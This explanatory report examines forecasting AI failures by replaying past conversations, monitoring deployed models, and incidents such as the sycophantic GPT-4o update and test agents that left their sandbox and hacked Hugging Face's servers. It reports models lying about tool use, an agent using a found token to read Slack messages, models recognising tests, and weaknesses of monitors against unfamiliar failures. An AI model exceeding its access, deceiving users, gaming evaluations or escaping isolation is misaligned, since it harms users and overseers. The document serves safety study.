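A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a stress test built from real messages that had made earlier models fail. Over the three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

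The replay's lead over the stress test depends partly on extremism, which accounted for three of the stress test's six misses. No model gave an unsafe answer about extremism in the stress test, so it predicted no change each time. Without that category, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the stress test in 7. When smaller changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the stress test in 16. The replay still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

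A developer also can't tell before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The 92% is the method's accuracy on changes that turned out to be large, so it isn't the probability that a given forecast will be right.

### Forecasting the rate

A replay also produces a failure rate, which a stress test can't do directly. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

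| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold increase. For harassment and fabricated facts, however, GPT-5.2's rates were much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates than the forecasts were.

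*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, which for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.67. For GPT-5.4, reusing the GPT-5.2 rates also gives a median error of about 1.5, so a low error doesn't by itself show that replay forecasts better than old rates. Neither does the correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even old rates correlate strongly with new ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the old rates.

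Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether the replay would beat the old rates. It gave each forecast *p* the score

−[*θ* log *p* + (1 − *θ*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *θ* is the real rate and a lower score is better. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 failures, but its average was slightly worse. The result was *p* = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the replay would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The test therefore gives no support to the claim that the replay is better overall. The large misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools.

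The replay was most useful where behaviour changed. For 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. The same was true for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fairly constant bias, which matters most when the old rate was already about right.

If so, a developer could use the replay to estimate only the change between the old model and the new one. It would replay the same conversations with both models, then multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the correction isn't reliable. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, it improves four forecasts and worsens four.

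The replay's estimates were also closer to the real rates than estimates from the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of harmful content (*p* = 0.047). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the real rates, and Williams and colleagues say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

### The calculator hacking forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, while the forecast suggested that the problem had almost disappeared.

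To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4)].

The first factor on the right shows the effect of using old conversations, and the second shows the effect of the artificial environment. Across all 20 failures, old conversations alone never caused an error larger than about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast.

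Williams and colleagues suspect the problem was mainly that the software generating the replies differed from the software behind the real ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. That would be encouraging, since a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. But the fix needs testing on another release before anyone can assume that errors this large are gone.

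The audit for new failures did better with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues retrospectively audited a replay of that model and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new form of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They call the result limited evidence because the audit had only one failure to find, and it was fairly common.

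The error in the GPT-5.4 forecast shows that an unrealistic environment can distort the rate of a known failure. It can also hide a new one from the audit. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained about three cases instead of about 70.

An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 responses. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. Their conclusion depends on the audit always detecting a failure that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

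### Whether the model can recognise a replay

A replayed conversation should give a model few signs that it is being tested, because the messages come from real people. To check this, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify them as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognized a test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

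| Source of the GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the detector misclassified seemed to involve schoolwork or people informally trying out the model.

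This is good evidence that replayed chats look like real ones, but forecasts can still fail for other reasons, as the calculator hacking forecast did. The comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, whereas a new model sometimes continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. That could make the replay easier to recognise.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each step depends on files, websites and error messages that may have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools.

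GPT-5.5 redid the last part of about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4. The tool simulator had the tool outputs from the original session, a copy of the code from that time in which it could safely run commands, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services.

OpenAI measured realism by showing a GPT-5.4 model the real and simulated versions of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. Without these aids, the model picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misaligned behaviour that were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

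OpenAI later replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's sessions (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged session, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. At PocketOS, an agent also used a token it had found, so replaying routine work can reveal this kind of behaviour without damaging a real system.

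A difference as large as 34 to 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the replayed sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated tools were also somewhat less convincing than before, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded sessions in which either model showed signs of recognizing a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

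The other is that the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be due to failures the monitor missed. Missed failures could explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a serious failure by Astra as one by Sol. That seems unlikely, but the true improvement could be smaller than 53%.

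### Public conversations as a substitute

The published evaluations of Deployment Simulation appear to come only from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarises the results for a wider audience, including the 92% figure. It doesn't test them or mention that the replay did not beat the old rates. Outsiders can't easily repeat the study because the conversations are private.

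Outside auditors can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would show a given failure less often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat could help an auditor identify the most common problems, but it gives weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

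Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was larger for some failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the grader couldn't see the reasoning.

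Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were much older than the behaviour. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six failures most closely connected with agents than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they are a poor substitute for long sessions with tools.

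Because anyone can use WildChat, researchers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated stress test, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

The agreement is surprising, since Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios and WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats. A model that behaves well in routine use may also behave well in extreme situations. Or common problems such as poor instruction-following may account for both scores, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.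 A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its ranking doesn't rule out this bias.

### Failures that a replay will miss

Each replay produces only one new reply, or the last part of an agent's session. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more of the conversation. Still, some failures develop because the user and the model influence each other over many messages. If the older model discouraged a user's delusion, the conversation may never reach the point where a more agreeable new model would make the delusion worse. The forecast rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, about a third of the real rate of 32.1. Simulating only one reply could explain the gap, but so could the artificial environment.

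Use also changes over time. In the median case, failure rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, though they didn't do this in the main study.

The method's clearest limitation is sample size. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a replay of 1 million, so Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to include more of the risky conversations.

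A better sample of old conversations won't help find failures that depend on an ability the old model didn't have. People had little reason to ask a chatbot to operate a company's servers when it couldn't, so their conversations contain few situations in which a new model could delete a database. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling wouldn't be enough for such risks and that developers need other tests to find them before release.

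## Monitoring after release

If stress tests and replays both miss a failure, a user will be the first to encounter it. The damage then depends on how soon someone notices and how many other people encounter it before the developer responds. Monitoring can shorten the delay, but only if several stages work in sequence.

### One session, stage by stage

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its login page. The agent finds an access token in a settings file and uses it to edit a customer database that nobody asked it to touch.

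The monitoring system first needs a log of the request, the agent's commands, their results and the version of the model. Compiling this log is difficult. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure is a recognised obstacle. In this example, the AI company may hold the conversation while the database provider holds the only record of the edit.

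Next, an automatic screen examines every session. It has to use little computation, so it may be a probe or a set of rules. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes a rule-based system called LivePlan that assigns each action to a phase of the work and looks for skipped phases and loops. Someone has to adjust those assignments by hand for every new agent. A language model that reads the raw transcript adapts more easily but needs more computation, so an operator might reserve a strong one for sessions the screen has flagged. That model can check whether the user's request gave the agent any reason to use the token. It may also read the agent's reasoning, although OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

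A person then reviews the cases that still look serious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the alert include the outcome at stake, a question that fits on one line, the options, a recommended option and the reason the system can't decide by itself. Good alerts are ones that engineers keep reading. The monitor only checks whether the case meets the rule for escalation, and the person decides what to do, such as stopping the run, revoking the token or restoring the database.

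Each stage misses some failures. The table shows how a hypothetical million sessions, 100 of which contain a failure, move through the stages. The screen catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The stronger model sends the reviewers 90% of the failures it receives and 2% of the harmless sessions. The reviewers recognise 90% of the failures that reach them.

| Stage | Sessions examined | Failures among them | Failures passed on |
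|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screen | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Stronger model | about 10,080 | 80 | 72 |
| Human review | about 270 | 72 | 65 |

The reviewers' job is manageable because about a quarter of the cases they see are real failures. But 35 failures never lead to a response, and the first stage misses 20 of those, which later stages can't recover. With perfect reviewers, seven more failures would lead to a response, compared with about 16 more with a perfect screen.

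### Reviewing a sample or screening everything

Human reviewers could instead read a random sample of all sessions. This gives an unbiased picture of common failures, but it is a slow way to discover a rare one. If a system examines a share *c* of sessions and recognises a share *d* of the failures in them, the average number of failures up to and including the first one it detects is

1/(*cd*).

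Reviewers who read one session in 1,000 and recognise 90% of the failures they see will, on average, detect their first failure after about 1,100 have occurred. The three-stage system examines every session and recognises 65% of failures, so on average it detects its first after one or two.

The screen loses its advantage for kinds of failure it wasn't built to recognise. If it catches one in 1,000 such failures, about 1,000 will occur before the first detection, and the small human sample does roughly as well. If it never catches them, only the sample will. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and a developer that replaces random reviews with complete automatic screening could become slower to discover new problems.

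*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many failures the screen misses. In the example, the screen misses 20 failures among about 990,000 unflagged sessions, so a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 2% chance of containing any of them.

### Blocking an action or reporting it later

A monitor that inspects the agent's work without making it wait causes little delay for the user. However, *Cadence* warns that a severe mistake can become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a monitor that needed 30 seconds to read the transcript could have explained the deletion but not prevented it. Human review has the same problem on a longer timescale. If the agent keeps working while a question waits for an answer, other actions may already depend on the rejected one by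 the time the rejection arrives.

A monitor that can block an action has to finish its check before the action starts. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, the run takes almost seven minutes longer. Each false alarm also stops legitimate work. With a 1% false alarm rate per call, about 87% of harmless 200-call runs would be interrupted at least once.

The operator can reduce both drawbacks by pausing for a check only before actions that are hard to reverse. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would be one or two calls in a run of 200. Checking only those would add about three seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. This approach is weakest at classifying actions, since a call that looks harmless may set off something irreversible.

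Later reports are still useful because a delayed monitor can use evidence of an action's consequences. When the agent proposes a change to a spreadsheet, a blocking monitor may have no evidence that the user meant something else. An hour later, the log contains the user's complaint. A delayed monitor can also compare many sessions and find a pattern that no single action would reveal.

Operators can't assume that users will watch an agent as it works. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time. They mostly gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they glanced at the run or just reviewed the final output. That is sensible when the output is code that somebody can still reject, but it doesn't protect against what the agent does along the way, such as using a token it wasn't given.

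### Staged release

A developer can also limit how many people encounter an undiscovered failure by releasing a new model to a small share of users first. Suppose a service has 100 million sessions a day, a new model fails once in 100,000 sessions, and monitoring detects one failure in 20. After the first detection, the developer needs a day to investigate and withdraw the model.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of sessions |
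|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average failures up to the first detection | 20 | 20 |
| Average time to the first detection | about half an hour | 2 days |
| Further failures during the day of response | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,020 | 30 |

With the small release, the same 20 failures occur before the first detection, but over a longer period. Nearly all of the benefit comes after detection, because fewer people are using the faulty model while the developer works out what to do. Staged release is therefore most valuable when investigation is slow, and it adds little if the developer can detect a failure and switch back to the old model within minutes.

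The example also shows why a first stage with no reported failures can be misleading. A week at 1% of traffic contains seven million sessions. If the monitoring system reports no failures but would detect only one in 20, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 117,000 sessions. At full scale, a rate that high would mean around 860 failures a day. The developer can tighten the bound by extending the first stage or improving the monitor.

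This assumes early users resemble later ones. If a developer starts with volunteers or its own employees, the first stage may contain many long coding sessions and very few conversations with people in crisis. Choosing the 1% at random avoids this problem, though a developer may reasonably prefer early users who understand the risk. OpenAI's internal trial of its long-running model was an early stage of this kind, and limited use and monitoring exposed behaviour that the tests had missed.

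### Failures the monitor wasn't trained on

Most of these calculations depend on the share of failures that the monitor recognises, which could be much lower for new kinds of failure. The share for new kinds is difficult to measure because commercial monitors have already been trained on most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a deliberately limited set of failures. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

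The training set contains about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and leaves out the seven kinds of failure used to test the monitors. In one kind, the assistant makes a tool call that returns an error, then tells the user it succeeded. In another, it secretly emails the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is a prime number. The others are jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme sycophancy, attempts to control the user, and scheming, in which the assistant's reasoning shows a hidden harmful plan.

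Feng and colleagues checked whether the omitted failures were absent from the training data by having a language model search samples of it for each one. The model usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of these were false positives. The rate was higher for controlling behaviour, at 7.8% of the guard model's training data, so that test may be somewhat less novel than the others.

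The main monitors are guard models, language models trained to classify a conversation as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured the share of failures it caught. They also combined a guard model with two detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs.

One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The model first learns to predict safe conversations from the training set. If it gives a token a probability of 20%, the token's perplexity is 1/0.2 = 5, and at 2% it is 50. The detector averages the tokens' perplexities over the conversation.

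The other detector looks at the guard model's internal activity. Let **a** be the list of numbers in its final layer for a new conversation, **μ** their average over safe training conversations, and Σ the matrix that describes how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

*D* = √[(**a** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**)].

With a single number, this is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. With many, it also takes account of which combinations are normal. The combined monitor adds the scores,

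*S* = *S*(guard) + *λS*(unfamiliar),

where *λ* is the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar failures.

The table shows the share of failures caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
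| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors to the guard model raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar failures, of which the guard model alone missed only about one in 11. For the seven unfamiliar kinds, the guard model caught about 31%, and adding the detectors raised that to about 39%, which closed only a small part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar failures.

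The three kinds at the bottom are the most worrying and the closest to the work of agents. Perplexity does badly on them because only a few words are unusual. If ten tokens in a 300-token conversation have a perplexity of 50 and the rest have 5, the average rises only from 5 to 6.5. A flattering answer with a hundred such tokens would raise it to 20.

When Feng and colleagues also trained the guard model on the other six kinds of failure, it caught 82% of the scheming conversations instead of 37%, but still only 2% of the insecure code. Making the guard model larger helped less than one might hope. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model with both detectors did as well as a guard model about 20 times its size. But adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model improved results by less than half a percentage point, possibly because its training settings were poor.

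### False alarms about harmless novelty

A detector of unfamiliar inputs also flags harmless ones. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language that was not in the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

If 2% of a service's traffic were in such a language, the Mahalanobis version would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 per million sessions to almost 30,000. It would flag nearly every speaker of the language, which would be hard to defend if the monitor could block replies.

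Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. This suggests that reviewers can reduce false alarms about a harmless kind of novelty with very little work. But the test included only the original kinds of failures, so it doesn't show whether the detector would still catch a harmful conversation in Swahili. Training the detector to treat a language as normal might also make it less likely to flag harmful uses of that language.

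The 1% threshold is a bigger problem for rare failures, because it would flag far more harmless sessions than real cases. In a separate comparison, whose averages differ slightly from the main results, Feng and colleagues halved the permitted false alarm rate to 0.5%, and adding both detectors raised the average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A large service would need a threshold much stricter than 0.5%, or a second stage to sort the flags. The detectors' benefit at such strict thresholds is unknown.

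These miss rates don't apply directly to commercial monitors, which train on many more kinds of failure. But the benchmark does show that a monitor's success on known failures doesn't reliably predict its success on new ones.

### Training a detector from a few examples

Once someone has found a new failure, the developer wants to catch the next case automatically, but may have only a few confirmed examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of the behaviour and compared using an equally small number of ordinary examples with using hundreds or thousands, which a developer will always have.

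The first task was to recognise spam, with up to 1,750 ordinary emails. The second was to recognise dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 340 honest ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, the five best kinds of probe caught on average 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers when they had the large set of ordinary examples. This is probably because three failures and three ordinary cases differ in many accidental ways, and a probe can learn from a larger ordinary set which differences to ignore.

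The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, raising the share of spam caught by around ten percentage points. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

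These results are promising for a developer that has just found its third case of a failure. But spam is an easy concept, and the researchers made the test easier by keeping only emails that the model had already classified correctly when asked. Training on the large ordinary set also slightly reduced the share of spam the probes caught when the researchers moved them from email to text messages. A probe built from three examples of one failure may therefore recognise close copies but miss the same failure in another setting.

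### Finding failures from users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method for finding the first examples of a failure without specifying the failure in advance. OpenAI has tried it on past ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change. It quotes its evidence, and models then group the cases by theme.

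A user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake from outdated sources, and when the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether to delete entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user lost all the data. The code would have looked reasonable to a monitor that checked it before the user ran it.

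Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Reviewers would find violations faster by starting with these conversations, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and those had twice the violation rate of the others, they would contain only about 18% of all violations.

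Sheahan also showed that the method could reproduce known differences between models. For example, it found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone. This is a reasonable check, but users had already complained publicly about that tone, and the check doesn't show how many unknown failures the method would find. In a separate test with expert labels, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than o1, so the method may improve with newer models.

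The method is least likely to find failures that users never discover or that they enjoy, like the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study. The tenant whose letter contains an invented deadline may thank ChatGPT and leave. The judges identified some failures that the user had apparently missed, but the search began with a change in the user's mood.

### How people miss rare failures

Human review is often the last check on these systems, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with visual searches. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

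Others have since found this low-prevalence effect in many kinds of search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when a target appears in 10% of searches or fewer. It also cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity is unlikely to be the only cause of the highest rates, since a well-hidden object is hard to find however often it appears. Still, training doesn't seem to remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as especially stubborn.

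Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was to insert short periods with many targets and tell people whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention, which suggests why instructions alone may not help.

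Reading a transcript is different from looking for a shape or a weapon in an image, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AI review. The effect probably matters most in the checks on unflagged sessions. In the earlier example, about one in four flagged cases that reach reviewers is a real failure, which is common enough to keep them alert, but only one in 50,000 unflagged sessions contains one. Reviewers who read thousands of unflagged sessions and report nothing may have missed a failure, which would lead the developer to overestimate how well its screen works.

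A developer can measure the share of failures that reviewers miss by mixing known failures into their work, then correct the count of real failures for that share. But this correction is likely to be too small, because the planted cases make failures more common and may keep the reviewers more alert than usual.

### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues collected statements from more than 200 workshop participants and from 87 papers. Much of what they found concerns information that the calculations above assume is available. Practitioners often lack reliable answers to compare a system's outputs with, so they can't tell what share of failures a monitor catches. They want agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a change is serious enough to act on. One participant said it was unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly, which would make even a perfect detector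 of little use.

Automatic surveys give developers limited feedback because, one participant warned, users ignore them unless they are unhappy. Detailed logs help investigators but can expose private conversations, and even logs without names may identify someone by the times and activities they record. Monitoring long agent runs is expensive, and participants said developers have little reason to offer it unless customers will pay. As a service grows, human reviewers find it harder to keep up.

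The workshops left open who should monitor, how often, and how to divide the work between people and automatic systems. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The right frequency probably depends on how much harm a failure could do. A daily check may be enough for a fault that causes small, correctable errors, but it is far too slow for an agent that can delete a database.

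The findings are a list of difficulties that people chose to mention, so they don't show how common each one is. The papers also date from June 2025 or earlier, and some gaps may have narrowed since. One gap is likely to remain when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see the sessions. If someone discovers a failure in those copies, the developer can issue a warning or release a better version, but can't make people stop using the old one.

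## How known failures came to light

Published accounts of six failures from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to work out who discovered each one and how long that took. One affected ordinary ChatGPT conversations for a few days. In the other five, agents being tested acted on real computer systems without permission. Nobody noticed three of these for weeks or months.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was in the model's general behaviour, so it could appear in any ordinary conversation.

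Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics like suicide. For its most advanced models, it checked for risks such as help with biological weapons. But it had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The failure occurred in routine use, which OpenAI's checks covered less well than extreme requests.

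Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used these ratings, among other measures. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well in both training and the test, and adding raters only makes the good result look more certain. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar weakness in users' ratings of Claude.

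OpenAI noticed the problem by watching early use and reading feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, and the faulty version was in use for about five.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's accounts don't include a count of harmful replies, but if one in 10,000 of those users had received a seriously harmful reply, about 50,000 people would have been affected. The delay was probably short because the fault was so common. Two days of feedback would be much less likely to expose a fault in one conversation in 100,000, since the few complaints would be hard to notice among all the others.

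### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including one built only for internal research, on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, while looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

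Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own alert to July 19 and the link to Hugging Face to July 20. Citing an OpenAI conference talk, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

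OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network but decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed.

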